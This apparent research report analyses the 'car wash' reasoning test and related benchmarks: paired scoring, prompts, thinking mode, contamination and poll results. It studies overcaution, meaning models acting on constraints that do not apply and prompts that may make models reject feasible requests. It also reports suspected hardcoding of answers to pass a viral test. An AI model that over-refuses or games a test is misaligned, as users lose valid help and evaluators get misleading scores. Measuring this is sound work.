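None of the three benchmarks directly tests Wunderlich's inference about business software. The nearest evidence comes from 27 HOB scenarios set at work. The 14 models averaged 93.1 per cent on these, the highest of HOB's seven areas of life, compared with 77.1 per cent on transport and 76.4 per cent on shopping. Li and colleagues caution that these differences arise partly because the areas contain different mixtures of constraints. The work scenarios are also short questions, whereas in a long business task, missing a condition early can spoil every later step.

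## Whether a model that says drive has taken the car into account

A model that recommended driving to every destination would pass the car wash test every time without considering that the car has to be there. Its score would be the same as that of a model that had considered it. Any test has this weakness if a hidden constraint applies in every question, because a model can then do well by always choosing the more cautious or laborious option, such as driving or hiring movers.

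A tester can tell the two cases apart by asking a second question in which the constraint no longer applies. HOB pairs its question about getting a car washed before a road trip with one in which the user needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. The car wash is just as close, but the user no longer needs the car there, so the expected answer is "walk". A model can answer the pair in four ways.

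| Washing the car | Buying a gift card | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer depends on whether the car is needed |
| Drive | Drive | Over-activation: the model acts on a constraint that does not apply |
| Walk | Walk | The model misses the constraint |
| Walk | Drive | Both answers are wrong |

Opper asked only the first question, so its results can't separate the first two rows.

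Pairing the car wash question with the coffee shop question from the distance experiments would expose a model that recommends driving everywhere, but not one that recommends driving whenever the words "car wash" appear. Pairing it with the gift card question can expose both, because that question still involves a car wash but gives no reason to bring the car.

### How paired scoring works

Paired scoring starts from two rates. The first, *pA*, is how often a model gives the constrained answer (here "drive") when the constraint applies. The second, *pR*, is how often it gives that same answer when the constraint has been removed. The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

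*S* = *pA* − *pR*

A model that always says drive has rates of 1 and 1, and one that always says walk has rates of 0 and 0, so both have a selectivity of zero. A model that picks between the two at random also averages zero. Only a model that always says drive for washing the car and walk for buying the gift card reaches 1.

Balanced accuracy, *B*, expresses the same result as a share of right answers. It is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

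*B* = ½(*pA* + (1 − *pR*)) = ½(1 + *S*)

Any model that ignores the constraint therefore gets 0.5, whichever answer it prefers. Ordinary accuracy, which counts only the questions where the constraint applies, is just *pA*. Subtracting one from the other gives the error that comes from leaving out the second question:

*pA* − *B* = ½(*pR* − (1 − *pA*))

Here *pR* is the rate of over-activation and 1 − *pA* is the rate of missed constraints. Ordinary accuracy overstates performance by half the difference between these rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, missed 8 per cent of constraints and gave the constrained answer 31 per cent of the time when the constraint did not apply. Half the difference is 0.115, so its accuracy falls from 0.92 to a balanced 0.805.

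Balanced accuracy weights the two mistakes equally, but a user might not. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives there for a gift card only wastes a little fuel. A person choosing an assistant could reasonably prefer one that errs towards driving, but that preference has no bearing on whether the model's answer depended on the car.

### How the researchers built CORE-100

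The figures for GPT-5.4 come from CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 matched pairs from the HOB team. HOB's own pairs were too loosely matched for this kind of scoring. The gift card version, for instance, also drops the road trip and adds a birthday, so a model could change its answer for an unrelated reason. The two versions of a HOB scenario differ in length too, by about ten words on average.

The two questions in each CORE-100 pair differ by at most two words, and the typical edit changes about two. Each edit had to remove the fact that creates the constraint without changing the user's goal or the two options. The gift card question would have broken this rule because it changes the goal. When the researchers ran the same check on 100 HOB pairs, only four met the limits on length and similarity that every CORE-100 pair met.

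The trained raters decided which pairs to keep. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. Each version had five raters, and at least four had to agree on the constrained action for the first version and on the other action for the second. Two more people then compared the versions side by side, and both had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

The versions without the constraint still sounded a little odd. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave them an average of 3.3 to 3.6 for naturalness, depending on the round, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the versions with it. The researchers had planned to require an average of 4 but settled for a minimum of 3 after seeing the ratings. Claude had drafted the texts, all in English. Strange wording might make a model more cautious, which could explain some of the over-activation on CORE-100.

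In July 2026 the researchers gave the questions to ten models, with no system prompt and each provider's default reasoning settings. Every model answered each version seven times, for a total of 700 answers with the constraint and 700 without it. As in Opper's test, the models had to choose between two options, and a program recorded the choice. This format kept them from answering "it depends", but it also avoided a serious grading problem.

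That problem appeared when GPT-5.4 graded 480 of the answers. When the grading instructions described the hidden constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. It applied the constraint to questions that no longer contained it, which is the mistake the benchmark was meant to detect. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, its grades matched the program's on all 480.

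### The ten models' results

The table lists the models in order of selectivity, which is also their order by balanced accuracy. The last column gives their rank by ordinary accuracy.

| Model | *pA* | *pR* | Selectivity | Rank by ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 2 (tied) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 2 (tied) |
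| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it ranks first by ordinary accuracy. But it also gave the constrained answer in 18 per cent of samples where the constraint did not apply, which puts it fourth by balanced accuracy. Under the same change of measure, GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. Some of the gaps between models are too small to mean much. For example, if only each model's most common answer is counted, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly applied the constraint in 19 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 17.

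All ten models over-activated more often than they missed a constraint, so ordinary accuracy overstated their performance by 4 to 11 percentage points. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the raters' selectivity of 0.867, and by less than 0.01. The raters could also decline to choose between the two actions, so such a small difference can't show which did better.

Most of Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes were systematic. The published figures imply about 129 wrong answers on the constraint-free versions, all in the same 19 scenarios, where it was wrong nearly every time.

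Judged by its most common answers, Llama 4 Scout answered both versions correctly in 41 of the 100 scenarios, gave the constrained answer to both in 39, missed the constraint in 19 and got one pair backwards. By the same measure, the ten models together answered both versions correctly in 720 of the 1,000 combinations of model and scenario, gave the constrained answer to both in 216 and missed the constraint in 62. In 23 per cent of the cases where a model usually gave the right answer with the constraint in place, it usually gave the same answer once the constraint was gone.

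Which mistake a model tends to make also depends on the test. In their study of models' internal numbers, Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of 14 models with and without the constraint. Seven were clearly more accurate with it, which means they over-activated more than they missed. Five were about equally accurate either way. The two GPT-OSS models were 10 and 19 points less accurate with the constraint.

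On CORE-100, by contrast, GPT-OSS-120B was 11 points more accurate with the constraint than without it. GPT-5.4 was also more accurate with the constraint, by 22 points on CORE-100 but only 3 in the 14-model study. The results are more consistent for Llama 4, which got both versions right 34 per cent of the time in the 14-model study. Selectivity scores, like scores on the car wash question, are therefore not fixed properties of a model.

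### Driving across the street for new tyres

Sixteen of the 100 pairs have a presence constraint like the one in the car wash question. The models acted on it in 73 per cent of samples, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for the other four constraint families. Over-activation was no more common than elsewhere, at 19 per cent compared with 21 to 28. Presence questions were harder because the models missed the constraint more often, and these 16 pairs account for nearly 70 per cent of all missed constraints.

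The clearest example is the question about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The raters largely agreed on driving, but the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average, slightly below chance.

The models also varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on the presence constraint in every sample, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so in 96 per cent. The rate was 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 28 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

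GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the presence constraints, though it never missed a constraint in the other four families and had the second-highest rate of over-activation. Its general leaning towards the constrained answer evidently doesn't extend to driving a short distance. The short distance may influence its answer more than this leaning does, as the experiments with coffee shops and car washes also suggested.

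This makes it less likely that models pass questions like the car wash one merely because they prefer to drive. Even if such a preference caused all the over-activation on presence questions, it would explain at most 19 of the 73 percentage points of correct answers. The other 54 points are the average selectivity on these questions, and they must come from the models answering the two versions differently. With only 16 scenarios, the true average selectivity could plausibly be between 43 and 64 points.

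### What Opper's passes can mean

A "walk" answer to the car wash question is easier to interpret than a "drive" answer. A model that recommends walking did not act on the need for the car, whatever it would say about the gift card. The 42 failures in Opper's single run therefore need no second question to confirm them. The 11 passes are only an upper limit on the number of models whose answers depended on the need for the car.

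Wunderlich writes that in the five models with perfect scores, contextual reasoning "consistently overrides the heuristic". Ten correct answers in ten runs show that a model's success was not a fluke, but they don't show that it took the car into account, because a model with a fixed preference for driving would get the same score.

A model's explanation is some evidence of whether it took the car into account. When a model chooses "drive" and writes that the car has to be at the car wash, the simplest interpretation is that this fact affected its choice, although a model can also choose for a different reason and give this one afterwards. Perplexity's two Sonar models gave other reasons for driving in the single run, so at least two of the 11 passes are poor evidence that the model took the car into account.

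A model can also recommend driving without mentioning that the car must be at the car wash, or mention this and still not recommend driving. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* scored the recommendation and the mention separately, using a list of phrases to detect the mention. In one set of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving six times and mentioned the requirement seven times, but did both only twice. The phrase list may have missed some unusual wordings, but counting "drive" answers would still have been a misleading way to measure how often the model connected the requirement with its advice.

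Only two of Opper's five perfect scorers, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, have paired results, and both were among the seven models that Li and colleagues found to over-activate. The seven also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which never answered "drive" in Opper's runs. Over-activation in general therefore poorly explains which models passed. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect record on CORE-100's 16 presence questions also suggests that it can act on such constraints, though the published results don't show how often it over-activated on those questions.

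The other three, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, appear in neither study. A second question would be most useful for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, because its explanation in the single run mentioned moving the car only in passing.

In a later debate on Opper's website, *The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?*, five newer models discussed the question without its opening sentence about wanting to wash the car. At first, only Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended driving, and the other four recommended walking. After reading one another's answers, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 switched to driving, giving it a three-to-two majority.

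GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all concluded that the user should drive if the car needed washing and walk otherwise, but Opper counted GPT-5.5's answer as a vote for driving and the other two as votes for walking. If the models had only chosen between the two permitted answers, without explaining their choice, readers could not have seen that they agreed.

The debate can't replace a proper partner question. Leaving out the purpose of the trip doesn't remove the constraint, because most people going to a car wash want to wash a car. The models also influenced each other, so their final answers don't show what each would have said alone.

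A proper check would have taken only 530 more calls, asking each of the 53 models the gift card question ten times. If a model said "drive" in all ten runs about washing the car and "walk" in all ten about the gift card, the exact intervals used earlier would put its rate of "drive" answers above 69 per cent on the first question and below 31 per cent on the second. Its selectivity on that pair would then be at least 0.38, enough to rule out a fixed preference for driving.

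## Prompts and answer formats that change the result

Opper gave every model the bare question and a fixed format for its answer. Other testers changed the text around the question, and some of their additions changed a model's answers from always "walk" to always "drive".

### Jo's six system prompts

Jo wanted to find out which part of InterviewMate's layered system prompt had led it to answer "drive". The study put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under six conditions, with 20 runs of each. One condition had no system prompt, and the other five used some or all of these layers:

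- a role, which told the model that it was an expert advisor
- a profile of a user called Sarah, who was at home with her 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway
- STAR, a scheme for structuring answers in job interviews, which told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result
- simulated notes of the kind a program might retrieve from a database, which mentioned that the car needed washing after a road trip

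| System prompt | Correct runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role | 0 |
| Role and profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 |
| All four layers | 20 |

The profile included the car's location, but the model still failed 14 times out of 20. STAR added no facts but removed most of the errors. The exact confidence intervals for the pass rate are 12 to 54 per cent with the profile and 62 to 97 per cent with STAR, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

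The smaller differences are much less certain. Jo credits the profile with 10 percentage points on top of STAR and the notes with the last 5, and concludes that the profile contributed twice as much. Those gains are only two runs and one run. There were three failures in the 40 runs with either STAR alone or all four layers. Even if the profile and notes had no effect, all three would fall in the same group about 23 per cent of the time.

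Jo let the model answer freely, so a program had to work out what each answer recommended. The first version looked for the words "walk" and "drive", and classed every answer that discussed both as ambiguous. It gave a pass rate of zero in all five conditions Jo had run by then (the one with the role, STAR and profile came later). Jo then replaced it with a version that looked for phrases recommending one or the other, such as "should drive", and this produced the results above.

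### Naming the task

Jo's explanation centres on the second step of STAR. Without it, the model can go straight from the short distance to a recommendation to walk. With it, the model first has to write down what the user is trying to accomplish. Jo gives two ways in which it might complete the line:

- "Get your car to the car wash"
- "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently"

After the first, driving is the obvious next step. The second reintroduces the person, which Jo argues makes walking plausible again. The task line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct runs and about the person in all three wrong ones.

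This fits the way language models build on what they have already written. The response times also suggest that writing more was not enough. The role alone raised the median time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, close to the 7.9 seconds for the role and STAR together, but produced no correct answers.

Jo did not compare STAR with a plain instruction to reason before answering, so the benefit may come from reasoning first and not from naming the task. The match between task lines and answers doesn't rule this out, because whatever made the model more likely to recommend driving on a particular run could also have made it write a task line about the car. Jo could have checked by supplying each version of the task line in turn and counting the answers.

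STAR may also make wrong answers harder to correct. Jo's follow-up question led the model to correct nearly all its wrong answers to the bare question. With the role and STAR, it corrected two of three, and with the profile added, it failed to correct its only error. Jo suggests that a structured argument for walking is harder for the model to abandon than a loose one. That is possible, but the prompts with STAR produced only four wrong answers, too few to show it.

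### The same scheme in a longer prompt

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, began with a software bug. InterviewMate had confused "should i walk or drive" with "tell me about yourself", which also has 22 characters, and had returned a stored answer. After Jo fixed this and three other bugs, the program answered "Walk".

By then, InterviewMate's system prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. It still included STAR, along with instructions to play a candidate in a job interview, "lead with specifics, not generalities", use exact numbers and keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. Jo tested this prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking mode off. The model got none of 20 runs right with the profile of a candidate for a job at Anthropic, and six right with a profile for a job at OpenAI. The ten-line prompt from the first study, which contained only the role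 and STAR, produced 100 correct answers in 100 runs.

Jo blames the order of the answer, arguing that "lead with specifics" makes the model state its conclusion first, so the reasoning comes too late to affect it. Jo quotes a reply that opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the STAR steps, noted that the user has to drive the car to the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

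The example shows that a model can commit to an answer too early, but it came from a separate manual test with another profile. Jo used a phrase list to check the 20 runs with the Anthropic profile and found no mention that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had only answered too soon, the reasoning that followed should have mentioned this at least occasionally.

The word limit may be a better explanation, because 60 words leave little room for four steps of reasoning. The instruction to play a job candidate could also have affected the answers. Jo cites another instruction, "Point first", as a cause, but it is not in the full prompt printed in the paper. The long prompt removed most or all of the benefit, but the study doesn't show which instruction was responsible, because the long and short prompts differed in several ways at once.

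Jo also did not test Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question. The newer model may have needed less help than Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear how much STAR contributed to its 100 correct answers.

The follow-up makes four corrections to the first paper:

- InterviewMate's original answer, "drive", came from an earlier and simpler prompt. It probably had more to do with the user's profile than with STAR, and Jo could not reproduce it.
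- The ten-line prompt differed from the one in the product, so the experiment did not validate InterviewMate's design.
- The separate contributions of STAR, the profile and the notes apply only to short prompts in which STAR is the main instruction.
- The first paper treated the product's prompt as fixed, although it kept changing and STAR probably became less effective as it grew.

### A repeat with Qwen3-14B

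A post on 11 March 2026 on the forum of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gave nearly the opposite result. In *The Car Wash Problem*, Wang repeated five of Jo's six conditions with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The model got 15 of 20 runs right with no system prompt, 5 with the role, 4 with the role and STAR, 16 with the role and profile, and all 20 with every layer.

The role cut the score from 15 to 5, the largest loss in Wang's study. Adding STAR then made almost no difference, while adding a profile brought the score back to about 15. Wang concludes that STAR suits Claude and a profile suits Qwen, but the role could not have lowered Sonnet 4.5's score in Jo's study, because it was already zero.

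The post is too unreliable to support firm conclusions about Qwen3-14B. Wang says the settings matched Jo's, but Qwen3-14B had thinking mode on and could write up to 10,240 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with Jo's limit of 512. The post lists the model itself as a co-author, and its analysis contains errors, such as giving the same confidence interval for 15 and 16 correct runs. It also reports that the model identified the need for the car in only 5 per cent of its reasoning on the bare question, although 75 per cent of its answers were correct. The counts may still be right, and if they are, a prompt that works well for one model can be useless or harmful for another.

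### Thinking mode

Qwen3-14B may have scored well on the bare question because it used thinking mode. Wang let the model reason first, and it answered correctly three times out of four. When Li and colleagues made it choose a word immediately, it gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings, by average odds of about 160,000 to one. The two tests differed in other ways, but reasoning is the most obvious explanation for such a large change.

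In Wunderlich's results, the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 answered "drive" in eight of ten runs and the non-reasoning version in none. If the two versions were equally likely to answer "drive", a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand such trials.

The evidence for Anthropic's models is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each scored zero out of ten at Opper's default settings, while a Hacker News user got "drive" from both with medium reasoning. Even if each model's true success rate at the default settings were 31 per cent, the highest compatible with those scores, both would answer correctly on a single try only about 10 per cent of the time. Reasoning therefore probably helped, although people are more likely to post surprising results.

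Kimi K2 Thinking got two of Opper's ten runs right and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro got none, even though both models reason before answering. A model can reason only about fuel, parking and the length of the walk, and then base its answer on those.

Text that an app adds to the prompt may also matter, but users' reports conflict. One user's stored memories seemed to make Claude Opus 4.6 recommend walking, but another commenter on felix089's post saw the reverse, with "drive" in a normal chat and "walk" in incognito mode. When that commenter tried again, the model recommended driving both times. Differences between single chats like these could easily be chance.

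### How a prompt can raise the score without making the model more selective

The right answer in all these tests was "drive", so a prompt could raise the score by making a model more likely to recommend driving whether or not the user needs the car.

For example, Li and colleagues found that at 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B's log-odds of walking were +2.4 for the car wash and +6.1 for the coffee shop. If a prompt lowered both figures by the same amount, the need for the car would still shift the log-odds by 3.7, but the model's answers could change a great deal.

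| Reduction in both log-odds | "Drive" to the car wash | "Drive" to the coffee shop | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.2% | 8 |
| 4 | 83% | 11% | 72 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95% | 5 |

The largest reduction gives a nearly perfect score on the car wash question, but the model would also tell almost everyone to drive 10 metres for a coffee. The moderate one greatly improves the advice about the car wash but causes some bad advice about the coffee shop. A general push towards driving can be useful if it is the right strength, but a tester can't tell from the car wash score alone whether it is too strong.

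To detect this, Li and colleagues looked at how a prompt changed selectivity, which is the rate of constrained answers when the constraint applies minus the rate when it does not. They tried three instructions on the 100 matched pairs in CORE-100:

- think step by step
- list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be accomplished
- break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires

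The researchers tested each prompt on four models and registered these 12 comparisons before running them. Only one improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, a 0.041 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity from breaking down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. For GPT-5.4, listing conditions barely changed the rate of constrained answers when the constraint applied, but raised it by 4.9 percentage points when it did not.

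A fourth instruction, which was not among the 12, asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 gave the constrained answer 31 percentage points more often on questions where no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions with a constraint fell by only 0.3 points, so a test containing only those questions would have shown almost none of this change.

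These trials do not refute Jo's result. The four models already satisfied between 87 and 100 per cent of the constraints, so they had much less room to improve than Sonnet 4.5, which scored zero on the car wash question. Only 16 of the 100 pairs concerned something that had to be at the destination. The instruction most like STAR's task step was the one that helped DeepSeek R1, but it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056. Jo never asked about an errand for which walking was right. A model prompted with STAR might answer such a question correctly, since a user buying a gift card has no reason to get a car to the car wash, but nobody has tested this.

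An overall score can mislead even when a test includes questions both with and without the constraint. On Li and colleagues' earlier benchmark, HOB, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly all ten times from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent. The whole gain came from questions without the constraint, where the share rose from 28.4 to 58.2 per cent. On questions with the constraint, it fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent. The same instruction improved GPT-5.4's results on both kinds of question in HOB but made the model less selective on CORE-100. The two benchmarks use different pairs, answer formats and grading, any of which could explain the different results.

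### Larger gains on impossible requests

Wu and colleagues report much bigger improvements on SaliTrap, their collection of impossible requests. They placed one of three instructions before each request and counted how often two models identified the problem and declined to go ahead.

| Added instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check first whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible | 57.4% | 42.5% |
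| Write a one-sentence verdict on feasibility, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Beware of a hidden premise that may be impossible | 47.8% | 34.7% |

The first instruction worked best for both models. Wu and colleagues suggest that the verdict required by the second instruction sometimes became a formality that did not affect the rest of the answer, but they did not test this explanation.

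Part of the improvement probably came from telling the models what to do once they had noticed a problem, since the first two instructions explicitly told them to stop. In Wu and colleagues' main test, GLM-5.1 had noticed the problem but gone ahead anyway in 44 per cent of requests, so an instruction to stop could raise its score without helping it notice more problems. But with the first instruction, the share of GLM-5.1's responses that never questioned the request also fell from 27.1 to 0.4 per cent.

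SaliTrap contains only impossible requests, so it cannot show whether Wu and colleagues' instructions also make models reject possible ones. Li and colleagues' results suggest that they might. On CORE-100, their instruction to list the necessary conditions, which resembles Wu and colleagues' first one, made GPT-5.4 act on constraints that were not there. To find out, Wu and colleagues would need to add their instructions to a matching set of possible requests.

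### Opper's case for context engineering

Wunderlich ends his report by recommending context engineering, which means choosing the examples and background given to a model. Opper's context features do this. He argues that the models are capable of answering the car wash question correctly but go wrong because they associate short distances with walking, and that relevant context can make the correct answer more likely.

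Wunderlich's evidence comes from a different task, which is using Opper's tool to build AI agents in conversation with a user. Claude Opus 4.5 passed Opper's acceptance test for this tool without added context, for about 45 cents. Wunderlich says a small model matched a leading one only after receiving curated examples. That may be a good reason to use examples when building agents, but it is weak evidence about whether they would help a model notice that a car has to be at a car wash.

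Opper could easily have tested the claim directly by running the small model ten more times with curated examples. It lists the model as "Oss-120b", presumably GPT-OSS-120B, which answered "drive" in one of its ten car wash runs. One commenter on felix089's post proposed an even simpler test, adding the sentence "The car I want to wash is here with me."

Other people's experiments only partly support the claim. Sarah's profile helped Sonnet 4.5 in some runs, but the long interview prompt, which contained far more background, did much worse than a ten-line prompt with none. Context seems to help most when it states the missing requirement. In CORE-100, GPT-OSS-120B chose the constrained action 98 per cent of the time when the question spelled out the requirement, compared with 86 per cent when it contained an irrelevant detail of similar length. But to spell out the requirement, a business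 has to know in advance which one the model will miss.

Curated examples could avoid this difficulty if a model learned from other errands to check what has to be at the destination. The examples would have to include errands where walking is right, because a model given only examples ending in "drive" might just learn to say "drive".

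## Retests after the question became famous

Wunderlich ran his first test days after the Mastodon post, too soon for the post to have entered the training data of the models he used. Later tests have to allow for the question's fame, which can lead a model to answer "drive" without reasoning any better. The question and its answer can enter the training data, the model can find them in a web search, or the developer can train the model on them deliberately.

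### Training on the question

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that the training text becomes more probable. If that text includes many articles that pair the question with the answer "drive", the model becomes more likely to give that answer, which researchers call contamination.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so contamination can affect only models trained later. It might not help them, because many of the answers people have posted to the question are wrong, including most of those in Opper's own data files.

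Li and colleagues warn that contamination from the viral question may have inflated their accuracy figures on questions where a constraint applies. They refer readers to Appendix H, which lists other limitations but does not analyse contamination. They add that paired scoring partly corrects for the problem, since memorising "drive" would raise a model's accuracy but not its selectivity.

*CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of creative puzzles, tests directly for contamination. The researchers took 580 puzzles that Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved in Russian but not in English, and had another model make three slightly reworded copies of each. They first offered Gemini only the reworded copies and "none of the above", to find out which positions in the list it favored. They then put the original in a position it tended to avoid. From its choices, they concluded that Gemini had probably been trained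 on the puzzles. The same check on the car wash question could show that a model had been trained on it, but not that the model needed that training to answer correctly.

The evidence for deliberate training is thin. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’*, online by 29 April 2026, reports that OpenAI had announced this with the words "at long last", and that ChatGPT now also answered a version of the car wash question correctly. The article doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's post mentioned the car wash, and no clearer statement by a developer about the question has turned up.

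The article also reports a suspicion that OpenAI had hardcoded both answers. ChatGPT still found only one R in "cranberry", which has three, so it had evidently not learned to count letters reliably. But the article describes no similar check for the car wash question. OpenAI could also have changed ChatGPT's system prompt, its default amount of reasoning or the model behind it.

### Answers found on the web

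Web search can help a model as soon as people start writing about a question. In the comments on felix089's post, one user shared a reply from Google Search's AI. The user had asked whether it knew about a car wash question, and had given it a hint by saying that most AI agents get the question wrong. The reply named the "Car Wash Test", gave the question, explained why models fail it and recommended driving. Other commenters thought the AI had found web pages about the test and summarised them. That is very likely, since the question had been famous for only about a week.

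In Wunderlich's trial, Perplexity's Sonar Pro mostly used the food-energy argument. It later retrieved pages about the test itself. In one Opper poll, its answer identified the question as the "car wash test", cited several web sources and explained that the car has to be at the car wash. In another, it used the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test to support its answer.

Searching can also mislead a model. When an Opper poll put the car wash 50 yards (about 46 metres) away, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro both recommended walking. Both cited search results about a similar trip of 100 metres, and Sonar Pro wrote that the analysis it had found recommended walking. Allen and Jo both used 100 metres in their versions of the question, so the source may have been a page about the test that quoted a model's wrong answer. Sonar Pro also chose walking in Opper's *I need to wash my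 car* poll, where the distance was 10 metres. These are only a few votes, but they are consistent with a model's answer depending on its search results.

### Polls on Opper's AI Roundtable

Visitors to Opper's AI Roundtable have repeatedly put the question to newer models. They choose the wording and the models, and each model normally answers once. Opper doesn't show when a poll took place, so the table gives the earliest date each poll is known to have been online.

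| Models | Wording | Answers for "drive" | Online by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Original | 12 of 34 shown | 15 June 2026 |
| 6, including GPT-5.2 | Original | 5 of 6 | Unknown |
| 6, including GPT-5.2 (a second poll) | Original | 5 of 6 | Unknown |
| 4, including Claude Fable 5 | Original | 2 of 4 | 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 (three polls) | Original | 3, 2 and 2 of 4 | Unknown |
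| 4, including Claude Opus 5 | Original | 4 of 4 | 4 September 2026 |
| 50 | "50 yards away" | 17 of 48 counted | Unknown |
| 6, in a debate | "Car wash is 50m away walk" | 3 of 6, then 6 of 6 | Unknown |
| 6 | "walk to the car wash or take my car" | 6 of 6 | Unknown |

The 35-model poll is the most informative because it is large and uses the original wording. At least 15 of its models had also been in Wunderlich's trial. Based on how often each answered "drive" in his ten runs, 5.4 of them would be expected to do so in the poll, and six did. These models seem to have performed much as before, although Sonar Pro now had help from the web.

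Another 16 were recent models that Wunderlich had not tested, and only six of those answered "drive". GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got it right, while Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 recommended walking. So did GPT-5.3 Chat Latest, whose name suggests it is a version used in ChatGPT. Most of the new models in this poll got the question wrong, although IBM's Marina Danilevsky believed that models had since learned it.

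GPT-5.2 recommended walking in the 35-model poll, as it had in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but answered "drive" in Opper's first two six-model polls in the table. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 before the question spread, so it can't have learned the answer in training unless OpenAI later changed the model without renaming it. Chance could explain the difference. If the model's true rate of answering "drive" were 31 per cent, the highest compatible with its February score, it would give that answer in at least two of three polls about 23 per cent of the time. The Roundtable may also have let it reason for longer.

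The debate began with a three-to-three split. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 first voted to walk, perhaps because of the word "walk" in the question. Opper records that all three changed to "drive" after reading the answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had no majority to follow, and none of the other three switched to walking, so the argument itself probably persuaded them. But the debate gave them the fact they had missed, much as a web page about the test would, so their final votes don't show that they would have found it alone.

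### Why the votes can't be compared with the February scores

Several newer models changed their answers from one poll to the next. Across three polls with the same four models and the original wording, only Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" every time. GPT-5.5 recommended walking in all three, alone in one Opper poll, with Gemini 3.5 Flash in another, and with Grok 4.3 in the third. It was right in two of the five polls in the table that tested it with the original wording. By the exact method used earlier, that result is compatible with any true rate from about 5 to 85 per cent.

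The polls also varied in format, with some letting models write a free answer and others giving them fixed options. One Opper poll offered only "yes" and "no" and ended in a tie. Claude Opus 4.7 voted "yes", which it took to mean walking, while Gemini 3.5 Flash voted "no" because the car had to be at the car wash.

The Roundtable also gives models text beyond the question. In one Opper poll, Claude Fable 5 ended its answer with "AttributedTo is null since this is round 1", which seems to refer to a form for recording which other model led it to change its answer. The published results omit these instructions and the models' reasoning settings, so readers can't tell how closely either matches Wunderlich's.

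The choice of models also affects the totals. In the 35-model poll, 35 per cent of the answers were "drive", compared with 20 per cent in Wunderlich's repeated runs. But the 35-model poll included no Llama or Mistral models, and the seven in Wunderlich's trial all scored zero.

### Models released later in 2026

Claude Fable 5 recommended walking in an Opper poll that was online on 9 June, the day the model was released. It suggested the user could "simply walk to drop off the keys", which would leave the car at home. It later answered "drive" in two polls with slightly different wordings. One was Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 also chose driving.

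The newest models with a result on the original wording are GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. In an Opper poll that was online by 4 September, all four answered "drive" and explained that the car has to be at the car wash. This may reflect real progress, but four votes are weak evidence. In the three polls with Claude Opus 4.8, seven of the 12 answers were "drive". If each newer model had the same seven-in-12 chance of answering "drive", all four would do so about 12 per cent of the time.

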